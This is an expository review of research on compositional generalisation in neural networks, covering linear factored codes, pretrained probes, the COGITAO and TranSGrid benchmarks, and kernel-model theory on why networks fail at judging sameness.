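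The researchers also measure decodability, which is whether the network's features contain the information at all. They train a new classifier on those features using images of every combination, including those withheld from the network. They compare networks trained on different fractions of the grid and describe three phases.

| Combinations seen | Accuracy of new classifier | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Internal code |
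|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Attributes entangled |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Some linear structure |
| Over 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, attributes nearly at right angles |

In the middle phase, the network's features fully determine the colour and shape of an unseen combination, but its own classifier often gets them wrong. For example, the features of an unseen blue cube may fall on the sphere side of the classifier's boundary between cubes and spheres. A classifier trained on blue cubes can place the boundary correctly, but recognising them then doesn't require compositional generalisation.

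These describe separate networks rather than stages in the training of one network. Coverage improves both the code and the accuracy, so the comparison can't show that linear structure makes networks generalise.

### Filling in a 4 × 4 grid

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a code is linearly factored, two combinations per value can be enough to recognise all the others. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, and training pairs each colour with two shapes and each shape with two colours. The vectors for the eight missing combinations can then be calculated from the eight seen in training.

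| | Cube | Sphere | Cone | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | red sphere − green sphere + green cone | red cube − yellow cube + yellow cylinder |
| Green | green sphere − red sphere + red cube | seen | seen | green cone − blue cone + blue cylinder |
| Blue | blue cylinder − yellow cylinder + yellow cube | blue cone − green cone + green sphere | seen | seen |
| Yellow | seen | yellow cube − red cube + red sphere | yellow cylinder − blue cylinder + blue cone | seen |

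Subtracting the green sphere from the red sphere leaves the difference between red and green, and adding this difference to the green cone gives the red cone. In a two-dimensional code, the red sphere might be at (1, 2), the green sphere at (4, 2) and the green cone at (4, 5). The red cone must then be at (1 − 4 + 4, 2 − 2 + 5) = (1, 5). Once all 16 positions are known, one can build classifiers that separate the colours and the shapes.

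Only seven of the eight combinations are necessary. The yellow cube, for instance, follows from the other seven by a longer chain of additions and subtractions. The published proof mistakenly treats the eight equations as independent, but its conclusion still holds because the sums are fully determined.

The arrangement of the eight combinations matters more. Suppose red and green appear only on cubes and spheres, and blue and yellow only on cones and cylinders. Every value still appears in two combinations, but no combination connects the two groups, so the position of a red cone can't be worked out. The proof avoids this with the cyclic arrangement in the table.

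It also requires the code to be exactly linear for both familiar and unseen combinations. Each combination must have equally many training images, and other properties must average out. The vectors for the 2*n* values must also span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, or seven for the 4 × 4 grid. Uselis and colleagues note that this condition can fail when an attribute has many values. For example, the vectors for different sizes might all lie along a single line.

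In real networks, small departures from linearity would add up. Each missing cell in the 4 × 4 grid depends on only three others, but with the 14 values of FSprites and *k* = 2, the most distant cells depend on a chain of 13.

The theorem also doesn't explain how a network acquires a linearly factored code. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch had strongly linear codes only when they were trained on more than 75% of the combinations, while the theorem requires just 50% of a 4 × 4 grid. A new network trained on half the grid therefore probably won't have the code that makes half enough. The result is more useful for a network that already has such a code, perhaps from pretraining.

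### Do pretrained networks already have such a code?

Uselis and colleagues took networks pretrained on large image collections, calculated a vector for each attribute value from two combinations containing it, and used these vectors to classify the remaining combinations. The best network on each dataset exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute, but no network was perfect on every attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, did best on attributes such as shape and size.

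The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers, called probes, on the pretrained features. The next table shows accuracy on unseen combinations in FSprites, first for a linear probe and then for a small neural network.

| Pretrained network | 25% of combinations seen | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| ResNet-50 (DINO) | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
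| Large transformer (DINO) | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| Large transformer (CLIP) | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

If these codes met the theorem's conditions, 14% of the combinations (two of 14 per value) would be enough for a perfect linear classifier. The best linear probe reached only 68% accuracy when trained on 25% of the combinations, and 86% when trained on 93%. All the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but the probes still needed training on a wide range of combinations. The test combinations were also "unseen" only in a weaker sense, because the pretraining images may have included them even though the probe's training data did not.

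Camposampiero and colleagues, in contrast, found that pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. They fine-tuned whole networks, while Uselis and colleagues left the pretrained features unchanged. Fine-tuning on a limited set of combinations may damage features that would otherwise have generalised, although the two projects also used different datasets and scoring.

Even very large datasets don't cover every combination. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web.

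### Is linear structure necessary?

The theorem of 2025 shows that linear structure can be sufficient for generalisation. In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that it is also necessary. They consider attributes with two values each and linear classifiers trained by a standard method. Whichever permitted subset of combinations they are trained on, the classifiers must label every combination correctly and assign the same probabilities to their answers. One kind of permitted subset is a starting combination plus one variant for each attribute, like the four training objects at *c* = 1 in the earlier table.

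Uselis and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the code must be linearly factored, with changes in different attributes shifting the vector at right angles to each other. The proof relies on this kind of training approaching the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For that boundary to stay the same whichever subset the classifier sees, changing one attribute must always shift the vector by the same amount.

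The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, and without it exact linearity isn't necessary. Suppose the red sphere is at (0, 0), the blue sphere at (1, 0) and the red cube at (0, 1). In a linear code, the blue cube would be at (1, 1). If it is at (1.2, 1.1) instead, the boundaries and probabilities change, but widest-margin classifiers trained on any three of the objects still get the colour and shape of the fourth right. A network can therefore deviate slightly from the proof's ideal and still recognise every combination. Uselis and colleagues call the requirement an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work.

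Their measurements of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model) and DINO fit this more modest reading. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for randomly initialised networks. Vectors for different attributes were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.1 (perpendicular vectors have a cosine of 0), compared with 0.32 in a random network. With probes trained on just 10% of the combinations, models with higher R² also recognised unseen combinations more accurately. This is a correlation across models, and better pretraining could have improved both R² and accuracy.

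Two other papers also find partly separate representations of attributes. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three models, the similarity between the vectors for two coloured shapes depended on whether the shapes shared a feature, not on which feature they shared. *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti et al., 2026) finds separate representations of attributes and objects in several pretrained models and uses them to recognise new pairings in benchmarks that include photographs.

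### Scenes with two objects

Most of these tests show one object at a time, and a purely additive code fails when there are two. The vector for a red cube and a blue sphere would be u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere), which is also the vector for a blue cube and a red sphere. Such a code could not solve CVR's shape-and-size task, where only the pairing of outlines with sizes identifies the odd image.

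A code can be good for recognising attributes without preserving which ones belong together. This may be why measures of a code's overall geometry don't predict success on every task. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested 26 pretrained networks on matching scenes by which shape was in which position, and found no significant correlation between standard geometric measures and accuracy.

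In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) find that CLIP records which attributes go together. Its vector for a scene is approximately the sum of a vector for each object. The researchers trained small networks to predict this scene vector from a list of the scene's attributes, then tested them on objects with unseen combinations of attributes. The right attributes could be identified from the predicted vectors with over 80% accuracy once training covered more than 30% of the objects. For CLIP's image vectors, accuracy in identifying the right objects never exceeded 20%. CLIP therefore seems to have a separate code for each familiar object instead of a general way to build that code from the object's colour and shape.

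Networks can learn a method that works for unseen combinations if their training is varied enough. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained new networks on scenes with up to two objects and tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the networks needed to see about half of them to identify the unseen ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was often enough, though with 125,000 the networks were still below chance at 30% coverage and became almost perfect at 40%. The codes that generalised best contained products of attribute vectors as well as sums. The products give "red and cube" a different value from "blue and cube" and so preserve the pairing. In the main experiments the networks received scenes as lists of symbols, but the researchers report similar findings for networks trained on images.

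## Can networks apply familiar operations in unseen combinations?

A network can name the colour and shape of a blue cube in either order, because neither answer affects the other. The order does matter for operations such as cropping and rotating, because each one changes what the next one works on. Suppose a small object has 1 2 as its top row and 3 4 as its bottom row, where the digits stand for colours. Cropping off the bottom row leaves 1 2, and a clockwise quarter turn then makes that row a column, with 1 above 2. If the turn comes first, the rows become 3 1 and 4 2, and cropping off the bottom row leaves 3 1.

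Mistakes can also carry over from one step to the next, as in CLEVR's question programs. An early step can produce an object unlike any that the network was trained on for a later step. For example, a network that has only been trained to crop objects up to six cells wide may fail to crop them after another operation doubles their width.

*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes several kinds of compositional generalisation and proposes tests for networks that process sequences. Systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn's term, here means the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training, and substitutivity is the ability to handle the replacement of a part with a synonym. A network trained on cropping and rotating only separately shows systematicity if it can do one after the other.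 A network shows productivity if it can perform three operations in a row after training on sequences of one or two. Images have no synonyms, so a visual test of substitutivity replaces an object with another of the same category.

### Early tests

In 2018, Barrett and colleagues built tests of this kind into PGM, their dataset of Raven-style matrices. Each test left different content out of the training data. The table shows the accuracy of WReN, their best network, on new matrices from the same distribution as the training data and on matrices with the withheld content. Random guessing gives 12.5% accuracy.

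| Withheld from training | Familiar content | Withheld content | Withheld content, with extra labels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second value of colour and size | 79.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| 40 of the 400 pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% | 56.3% |
| 4 of the 20 pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| 7 of the 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| All rules on the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
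| The upper half of colour and size values | 69.3% | 17.2% | 15.5% |

WReN was much more accurate on new pairs of familiar triples (41.9%) than on new triples. Barrett and colleagues conclude that it had learned to combine relations and attributes instead of memorising each combination. That is plausible, but some of this accuracy may not come from combining rules, because a solver that follows only one of the two rules can still eliminate some wrong answers. PGM's rules also apply in parallel, so their order doesn't matter, and recombining them is more like recombining attributes than performing operations in sequence.

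The extra labels in the last column named the relations, objects and attributes in each training matrix, and WReN had to predict them along with the answer. Training with these labels raised its accuracy by 14 points on unseen pairs of triples and by almost 25 on unseen pairs of attributes. Accuracy on familiar content also rose, so accuracy on the unseen pairs was still 18 and 22 points lower, respectively.

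*A Study of Compositional Generalization in Neural Models* (Klinger, Adjodah and colleagues, 2020) tested productivity and substitutivity with ConceptWorld, a generator that draws small images from definitions written in a logical language. One definition can be used inside another, so a row of squares can become part of a larger pattern. In the easiest test, networks learned to classify rows of one or two squares as all red, all blue or mixed, and then classified rows of three, five and seven. A ResNet did best and lost only a little accuracy on the longer rows.

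A harder test used chains of coloured keys and locks. The networks had to distinguish between chains that lead to a gem, chains with a break, and a plain square. After training on chains of one or two steps, the networks reached an F1 score of about 0.6 on chains of three steps. F1 combines the share of a network's detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects. A network that always recognised the plain square and guessed between the two kinds of chain would average about 0.67 over three equally common classes, so these networks had learned very little about longer chains.

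The networks did worse on the substitutivity tests. Those that had learned to recognise a 2 × 2 checkerboard of single cells could not recognise a 4 × 4 one made from solid 2 × 2 squares, although some still recognised plain red and blue squares at the larger size. In another test, a red square and a five-cell shape belonged to the same category. Networks that had seen sequences of red squares had to classify sequences with the five-cell shape in place of the square, and all did poorly. Teaching the categories before the sequences made every network worse except ResNet, which improved slightly. Klinger and colleagues suggest that a curriculum doesn't help a network that has no mechanism for composing what it has learned.

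### COGITAO

*COGITAO* tests sequences of operations. Each problem shows coloured objects on a grid, and the network must draw the grid after every object undergoes the same series of transformations. The generator has 28 transformations in ten families, including moving an object by one cell, rotating it, mirroring it, cropping it, filling its holes and duplicating it. Since the network produces a whole grid, it can't succeed by eliminating candidates as it might in PGM.

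A task code lists the transformations the network must apply, in order, with one token for each, so "translate up, rotate" and "rotate, translate up" have different codes. Unlike CVR's task number, the code identifies the parts of the rule, so a network that can interpret it doesn't have to infer the rule before applying it.

The researchers devised three tests of composition:

- In C1, a network trains on single transformations and most pairs of them, and is tested on a withheld pair.
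- In C2, it trains on pairs only, and is again tested on a withheld pair.
- In C3, it trains on single transformations and all pairs, and is tested on sequences of three.

Each test was run with five different sets of transformations. Every network trained on 100,000 examples and had about 1.2 million adjustable weights. The grid transformer has extra information about positions and objects. The looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly and learns when to stop, which ought to suit multi-step tasks. LLaDA, originally a language model design, starts from a blank answer and fills it in gradually. An answer counts as correct only if every cell of the 20 × 20 grid is right.

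| Network | C1: seen / unseen | C2: seen / unseen | C3: seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 16.5% / 0.0% | 17.8% / 0.0% | 29.4% / 4.0% |
| Grid transformer | 59.8% / 0.0% | 68.5% / 0.0% | 63.3% / 8.3% |
| Looped transformer | 81.0% / 0.1% | 79.0% / 0.1% | 82.0% / 7.2% |
| LLaDA | 44.9% / 0.0% | 46.2% / 0.0% | 84.1% / 7.8% |

The looped transformer was the best network on familiar sequences in C1, but it solved only about one in a thousand problems with a withheld pair, and the other networks solved none. The networks did not fail because the individual transformations were too hard to learn. In a separate experiment on ten of the transformations, the grid transformer scored at least 99.4% on each after 100,000 examples and at least 80% after 10,000. With 100 examples, no network produced a correct grid for any transformation.

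Strict scoring doesn't explain the zeros either. In follow-up runs on one of the C1 sets, the grid transformer got more than 91% of all cells right on the withheld pair, but most cells are empty background. It got between 29% and 46% of the cells belonging to objects right. The researchers also kept whichever version of each network did best on a separate sample of unseen sequences, which should have helped.

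The C3 averages hide large differences between sets of transformations. LLaDA solved 24.5% of three-step problems involving changing colour, padding and filling holes, but only 1.2% of those involving translation, rotation and mirroring.

### How the networks fail

The researchers describe two kinds of failure. In the first, which they call in-domain bias, the network performs a sequence it learned in training instead of the one in the code. For example, it might move an object right when the code specifies up. In the second, structural composition failure, the network performs the trained sequences well but can't separate and recombine their parts.

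To detect the first kind, the researchers measure "stubbornness", the share of answers that match the result of some sequence from training. In four runs of the grid transformer on one C1 set, stubbornness was 12%, 17%, 0% and 73%. Accuracy was close to zero in all four, so networks with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. The measure can also count correct answers as stubborn. In one run with translations only, 17.8% of answers were correct and 88.8% were stubborn, which adds up to more than 100%. The overlap probably occurs because a sequence such as up, down, left has the same result as left alone.

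A second group of tests keeps a single transformation and changes its surroundings. The table gives the range of scores for the four transformer-based networks.

| Change between training and test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 objects instead of 1–2 | 93.8–99.5% | 78.9–90.1% |
| Larger grids | 82.0–98.5% | 2.1–77.0% |
| Larger objects | 57.6–92.0% | 22.5–27.2% |
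| Irregular, multicoloured objects | 46.2–86.9% | 19.0–37.5% |
| All of these together | 70.0–95.0% | 0.0–10.1% |

A ResNet did better than any of them with more objects (99%) and with larger grids (95%), presumably because it applies the same filters at every position. It had almost no success in the composition tests, even on familiar sequences. But it received the task code only after it had processed the image, so that comparison is weak evidence about convolution.

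Every network scored between 89% and 100% on moving larger objects, but 0% on rotating them or cropping their top edge. Object size also matters for the composition tests, because one withheld pair in C1 duplicates an object to the right and then crops its outline. Duplication can make an object twelve cells wide, while the networks had practised this kind of cropping only on objects up to six cells wide. They may have failed on that pair because of the object's size rather than the new combination.

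### Is it the architecture or the training set?

The researchers attribute the near-zero scores to "a structural inability of the architecture to generalize compositionally". They trained the grid transformer on up to a million examples and for up to 100 passes through the data, and enlarged the looped transformer to 25 million weights. None of these changes clearly improved scores on unseen sequences.

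But these experiments never increased the number of different sequences. COGITAO can generate millions of rules, yet each experiment used only three transformations, which make three single-step sequences and six ordered pairs. C1 withheld one pair, in one or both orders, which left seven or eight sequences for training. Networks trained on four or five sequences in C2 and nine in C3. If the experiments included pairs such as "rotate, rotate", each total is three higher.

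With only eight training sequences, a network can learn a separate routine for each one and fit the data perfectly without learning what the individual tokens mean. More examples of the same eight sequences don't change that. Uselis and colleagues found the same with attributes, where extra images of familiar combinations barely helped but images of new combinations did help.

C3 has a further problem. Every code has four slots, and unused slots hold a token that means "do nothing". During training on one or two transformations, at least one of the slots used in the three-step test always held this token. A network could therefore fail the test because it had learned to ignore that slot, even if it could perform three operations in a row.

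In a version of C1 that uses only translations, the grid transformer solved between 30% and 51% of unseen pairs, depending on the training run. This is some evidence against a general inability, since the architecture can combine very simple operations, though far from reliably. A better test would raise the number of transformations from three to 28 while holding the number of examples constant. The generator can already produce the 784 possible sequences of one or two steps, without repeating a transformation. Until someone runs this experiment, the failure on unseen pairs could be due to the architecture, the narrow training set or both.

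### Large models with five examples

The researchers also gave versions of these problems to five large language models from 2025, with the grids written as numbers. Each prompt contained five solved examples and one new problem. The transformations had descriptive names such as "translate_up" in one condition and codes such as "t1" in the other, where the model had to work out their meaning from the examples. Each test had 50 prompts, and the table shows how many the two best models answered correctly.

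| Test | Gemini 3 Pro, named / coded | OpenAI o3, named / coded |
|---|---|---|
| Pair shown in the examples | 39 / 28 | 19 / 13 |
| Unseen pair, after single steps and pairs | 14 / 18 | 4 / 8 |
| Unseen pair, after pairs only | 11 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| Unseen three-step sequence | 24 / 15 | 6 / 13 |

The other three models solved at most two problems on any test with unseen sequences. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been trained on COGITAO, did far better than the small networks, but its accuracy on named transformations fell from 78% on demonstrated pairs to 28% on unseen ones. It did better on three-step sequences than on unseen pairs, so the effects of novelty and length are not simply additive.

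According to the researchers, models do significantly better when the transformations have names. But across seven tests, two of which had changed surroundings, o3 did worse with named transformations in six. Each test had 50 prompts with one attempt at each, so differences of a few problems mean little. Newer models may do much better.

### TranSGrid

COGITAO's codes list the operations to perform. *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) introduced TranSGrid, a task in which the model has to find the operations itself. The model receives two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must write a sequence of actions that turns the first into the second. The ten actions shift a row or column cyclically, swap it with its neighbour, or rotate a 2 × 2 block. Applying them at different places gives 86 distinct moves. A program executes the model's answer and accepts any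 sequence that produces the target board.

The difficulty comes from actions that partly undo each other. Consider two rows of three digits:

| Step | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 | 4 5 6 |
| Rotate the left block clockwise | 4 1 3 | 5 2 6 |
| Rotate the right block clockwise | 4 2 1 | 5 6 3 |
| Rotate the left block anticlockwise | 2 6 1 | 4 5 3 |

The 4 and the 5 move and then return to where they started, so the final board doesn't show that they moved. Other combinations use five actions to swap just two digits. Qi and colleagues wrote 12 such combinations and used zero to three of them in each of TranSGrid's 4,800 problems.

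They trained seven transformers on 30 million problems with solutions of one to nine actions. They then compared the models' performance on TranSGrid and on an ordinary held-out test, which used new problems generated by the same procedure as the training data. Both tests include problems with solutions of up to 12 actions. The table shows three of the seven models.

| Weights | Ordinary test | TranSGrid | 1–4 actions | 5–8 actions | 9–12 actions |
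|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 million | 25.8% | 16.1% | 46.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 11.13 million | 71.3% | 32.1% | 71.1% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| 88.43 million | 79.6% | 55.3% | 95.9% | 54.3% | 15.8% |

The 15.8% score on the hardest part reflects difficulty with both interaction and length, because about three quarters of those problems have reference solutions longer than any in training. The 54.3% score on problems with five to eight actions is better evidence about interaction, because those lengths all appeared in training and the larger models kept high scores over most of the same range in the ordinary test. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that productivity is an incomplete measure, since a model can fail on unfamiliar combinations of ordinary length.

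The gap may be partly due to how rare these combinations were in training. If the moves in the training sequences were chosen uniformly at random, three successive moves would form the pattern in the example about once in 32,000 times.

TranSGrid's ordinary test is also informative, because its 30 million training problems could cover less than 1% of the roughly 4.7 billion possible five-move sequences. A transformer that solves most problems of this length must be applying familiar moves in sequences it has never seen. That is evidence against the idea that transformers in general can't recombine operations, and it makes the small number of sequences in COGITAO a more likely explanation for the poor results there. The comparison isn't conclusive, because TranSGrid's models had 300 times as many training examples, most were much larger, and they wrote lists of actions instead of drawing grids.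 TranSGrid's training set also almost certainly included all 7,396 ordered pairs of moves many times, whereas COGITAO's C1 tests pairs that were withheld from training.

### Two ways to make the test easy

Qi and colleagues then changed TranSGrid to resemble earlier tests. In the decoupled version, solutions have up to nine steps, and the actions in each solution affect separate parts of the board. The other version is named after SCAN, a language benchmark whose commands spell out what to do. In this version, the model receives every action except the last. The table shows the largest model's results when it gives one answer and when it gives eight, of which at least one must be right.

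| Test | One answer | Any of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid | 55.3% | 61.6% |
| Decoupled version | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| All but the last action given | 65.3% | 78.4% |

Decoupling the actions, so that each affects a separate part of the board, brought the largest model almost back to its ordinary score without shortening any of the solutions. Decoupled actions give the same result in any order, so recombining them is something like recombining attributes. Qi and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that models struggle to learn how actions interact. But decoupling also leaves each action's effect visible on the final board, which makes the actions easier to identify, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

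Supplying most of the solution helped less than Qi and colleagues' summary suggests. They report that either change restores performance to roughly the level of the ordinary test, but with a single answer the largest model was still 14 points below it. To choose the last action, a model has to work out what the board looks like after all the earlier actions, which seems to be hard in itself.

Many earlier tests contain one of these simplifications. PGM's rules hardly interact, although the solver has to infer them. COGITAO's transformations do interact, but the code specifies them. Qi and colleagues also place Compositional-ARC, a later grid benchmark, among the tests whose input specifies the actions. A high score on such a test shows only that a model can solve the simplified problem, but a low score is more serious because the model has failed even with help.

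### What a sound test must report

The four benchmarks differ so much that their scores can't be compared without knowing what the networks had already seen.

| Test | Parts in training | Combinations in training | Steps or rules, training → test | Is the rule named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM, withheld pairs | 29 triples | 360 of 400 pairs | 2–4 → 2–4 | No |
| ConceptWorld, keys and locks | Coloured squares | Chains of two lengths | 1–2 → 3 and 5 | No |
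| COGITAO, C1 | 3 transformations | 7–8 sequences | 1–2 → 2 | Yes |
| COGITAO, C3 | 3 transformations | 9 sequences | 1–2 → 3 | Yes |
| TranSGrid | 86 moves | Up to 30 million sequences | 1–9 → 1–12 | No |

A report on a test of unseen combinations should state which operations the network saw in training, and in what form. Training on cropping doesn't make the operation familiar enough if the test requires cropping a much larger object, or puts the cropping token in a slot that was always empty during training. Researchers should also test each operation separately under the conditions the combination will create.

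Studies need to report the number of different combinations separately from the number of examples. In C1, the 100,000 training samples covered only eight sequences, with more than 12,000 examples of each. It also matters whether the test withholds a pair of operations or only a longer sequence made from familiar pairs.

Papers should report depth for both training and test, with separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar lengths. The hardest part of TranSGrid, for example, has a single score that combines nine-action solutions with longer ones, which hides any difference between them.

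Finally, the report should say whether the input names the rule or the network has to infer it. A wrong answer on an inferred rule could mean that the network misidentified the operations or couldn't carry them out. Running both versions of the same problem, as COGITAO did with large language models, helps to tell these apart. If a network fails just as often when told which operations to perform, identifying them was not its main difficulty.

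## Why can a network master the training tasks and still fail on new combinations?

COGITAO's looped transformer solved 81% of problems with familiar sequences of operations but only about 0.1% of those with an unseen pair of operations. This can happen because many functions fit the same training examples but can give different outputs on other inputs. Which of these functions a network ends up with depends on how it learns. Theorists have worked this out exactly for some simple learners, and their results suggest why a network that recognises attributes in new combinations may still fail to judge relations between them.

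### Models that add up parts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study kernel models. A kernel model turns each input into a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each feature. Its output for an input x can also be written as a sum over the training examples:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the features of x and those of training example xᵢ, and training determines the numbers aᵢ. The model's output for a new input therefore depends on that input only through its similarity to the training examples. The linear probes that Uselis and colleagues trained on frozen networks are kernel models. A network with all its weights trained also behaves much like one if it is very wide or starts with large weights, because its features then barely change during training.

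Lippl and Stachenfeld call a representation compositionally structured if the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red cube is then equally similar to a blue cube and a red sphere, and less similar to a blue sphere. This is close to a best case for composition, since the model can't rely on accidental resemblances between particular colours or shapes. An infinitely wide network with random weights preserves this property when such inputs pass through it, so the theory also covers many features that mix the parts together.

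Their main theorem describes what these models do with new combinations. The output is a sum of one value for each part, plus one for each partial combination that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two parts, it gives

training pair: f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₁₂(x, y)

new pair: f(x, y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y)

The proof groups the training examples by what they share with the new input. Some share its first part, some share its second and some share neither, but none share both. Each group's total contribution depends only on the shared part. The term f₁₂ lets a kernel model fit any training labels but contributes nothing to a new pair, so the model can master its training set in a way that doesn't help it on new pairs.

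### Why sameness is harder than colour

Adding a score for color, f₁, to a score for shape, f₂, is enough to identify either attribute. To decide whether an object is red, a model can set f₁ to +1 for red and −1 for blue, and f₂ to zero for every shape. A blue cube then gets −1 even if the model has never seen one.

Sameness is different. Suppose a model sees one shape on the left and one on the right, and a positive score means "same". Shapes A and B have both appeared on each side in training, but only with other shapes, so all four pairs of A and B are new. The score for each is g(left) + h(right), and therefore

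f(A,A) + f(B,B) = g(A) + h(A) + g(B) + h(B) = f(A,B) + f(B,A)

A correct model needs a positive total on the left of this equation and a negative total on the right, which is impossible. If a model scores AA at 3, BB at 1 and AB at −1, then BA must score 5, when it should be negative. At least one of the four answers will be wrong, however long the model trains. This holds only if all four pairs are new, because f₁₂ could correct any pair that appeared in training.

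Lippl and Stachenfeld tested a version of the task in which items belong to hidden groups. The model learns that A matches B and B matches C, and must infer that A matches C. Kernel models learned the training pairs but failed on the new ones. The researchers also tried 1,800 pretrained models designed to encode attributes separately, and none generalised systematically.

Some relations, such as "the left object is larger", avoid this problem because they are additive: a model can subtract the right object's size from the left's. A kernel model can therefore learn to tell which object in a new pair is larger, but under the theorem's conditions it can't learn to tell whether their sizes match. Many rules in CVR and the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test depend on matching. With a linearly factored code, two combinations per value can be enough for a model to recognise the rest, but an additive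 score computed from that code still can't be used to tell whether two objects have the same attribute.

### Leaks and shortcuts

Kernel models can also fail on tasks that could be solved by adding up a value for each part. Suppose a model learns to output +1 for a red cube and −1 for a blue cube, and the test uses spheres. Ideally it would put all the weight on colour. But gradient descent, the standard training method, leads a kernel model to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1, so the model puts some of the weight on the combination "red cube", which a red sphere lacks. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

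The score for a red sphere depends on how strongly the features represent colour and shape separately. If each accounts for a share S of the representation, their combination accounts for the remaining 1 − 2S, and the score is S/(1 − S). This gives 0.67 when S = 0.4 and 0.25 when S = 0.2. Both scores have the right sign, but noise can more easily flip the sign of the smaller one.

When the answer is a quantity, the leak produces an error directly. In one task, each symbol stands for a number from −4 to 4 and the model must add two of them. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that if *p* of the symbols appear in training with every other symbol, and their values average zero, the model multiplies the correct answer to a new sum by

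m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

With S = 0.4, the model's answer to 3 + 4 is 4.7 when *p* is 1, 5.6 when *p* is 2 and 6.2 when *p* is 4. Wider coverage shrinks the leak, which is consistent with Uselis and colleagues' finding that new combinations help more than extra images of old ones.

A shortcut bias arises when one part happens to predict the answer in training. Suppose we add a red sphere, labelled +1, to the red and blue cubes in training, then test the model on a blue sphere. The only training sphere is labelled +1, so shape alone is enough to classify two of the three training examples correctly. At S = 0.4, the blue sphere scores −0.635 for its colour and +0.165 for its shape, or −0.47 in total. Without the red sphere in training, it would have scored −0.67, so adding a correctly labelled example weakened the model's answer to the new combination.

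A stronger shortcut can lead a model to the wrong category on new combinations. In another task, the first part of the input is a context that determines whether the second or third part decides the category. The second and third parts have six possible values each, three for each category. The test withholds pairs in which the second part indicates category 2 and the third indicates category 1. When the context selects the second part, the correct answer is therefore mostly category 1 in training but always category 2 on the withheld pairs. The reverse is true when the context selects the third part. A model that learns to predict the category from the context alone gets every withheld case wrong.

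### What deep networks did

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits, and residual networks and vision transformers on small photographs. Each image category served as a part. The table shows their results on the context task.

| Withheld pairs of values (of 36) | Training answers that context alone predicts | Deep networks on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | Above chance |
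| 4 | 56% | Above chance |
| 9 | 67% | Below chance |

On the addition task, the networks' answers to new sums were too close to zero, by an amount roughly proportional to the correct answer, as expected from the memorisation leak. The error was smaller when training covered more combinations. It was also smaller when the two images were further apart, which weakens features that fuse them, though in vision transformers distance had only a slight effect on the error.

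The theorem does not cover these observations. The convolutional networks' features changed substantially during training, and the size of their errors did not follow the formula. The residual networks and transformers had not fully learned the training pairs either, which may have affected their results. Additive formulas still described the networks' answers to new combinations well. But adding parts was enough to solve both tasks, so the good fit is evidence that deep networks tend to add when adding works, not that they can only add.

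### Networks that change their features

A network that learns new features can avoid the failure the theorem predicts. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small fully connected networks on the task with hidden groups. Networks that started with large weights behaved like kernel models and failed on new pairs, while those that started with tiny weights, which force the features to change, succeeded. Training from tiny weights favours solutions with few distinct features, so a single hidden unit can learn to respond to several overlapping pairs of matching items, including a pair that never appeared in training. Convolutional networks avoided the failure only partly. They failed completely on new pairs when the two digits lay on top of each other, and did better when the digits were further apart.

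Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, examine sameness itself. They vary a setting that controls how much a network's features change, from "lazy" (hardly at all) to "rich". Their networks receive two symbols, each a random vector, and the test uses symbols that never appeared in training. One solution available to such a network takes a single measurement of each symbol, u and v, and computes

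score = |u + v| − ρ|u − v|

With ρ = 10, two symbols that both measure 3 score 6, while symbols that measure 3 and 1 score 4 − 20 = −16. No sum of one value for u and another for v can penalize a difference between the measurements in this way. This version correctly classifies every matching pair and about 94% of the others, and a larger ρ makes it more accurate.

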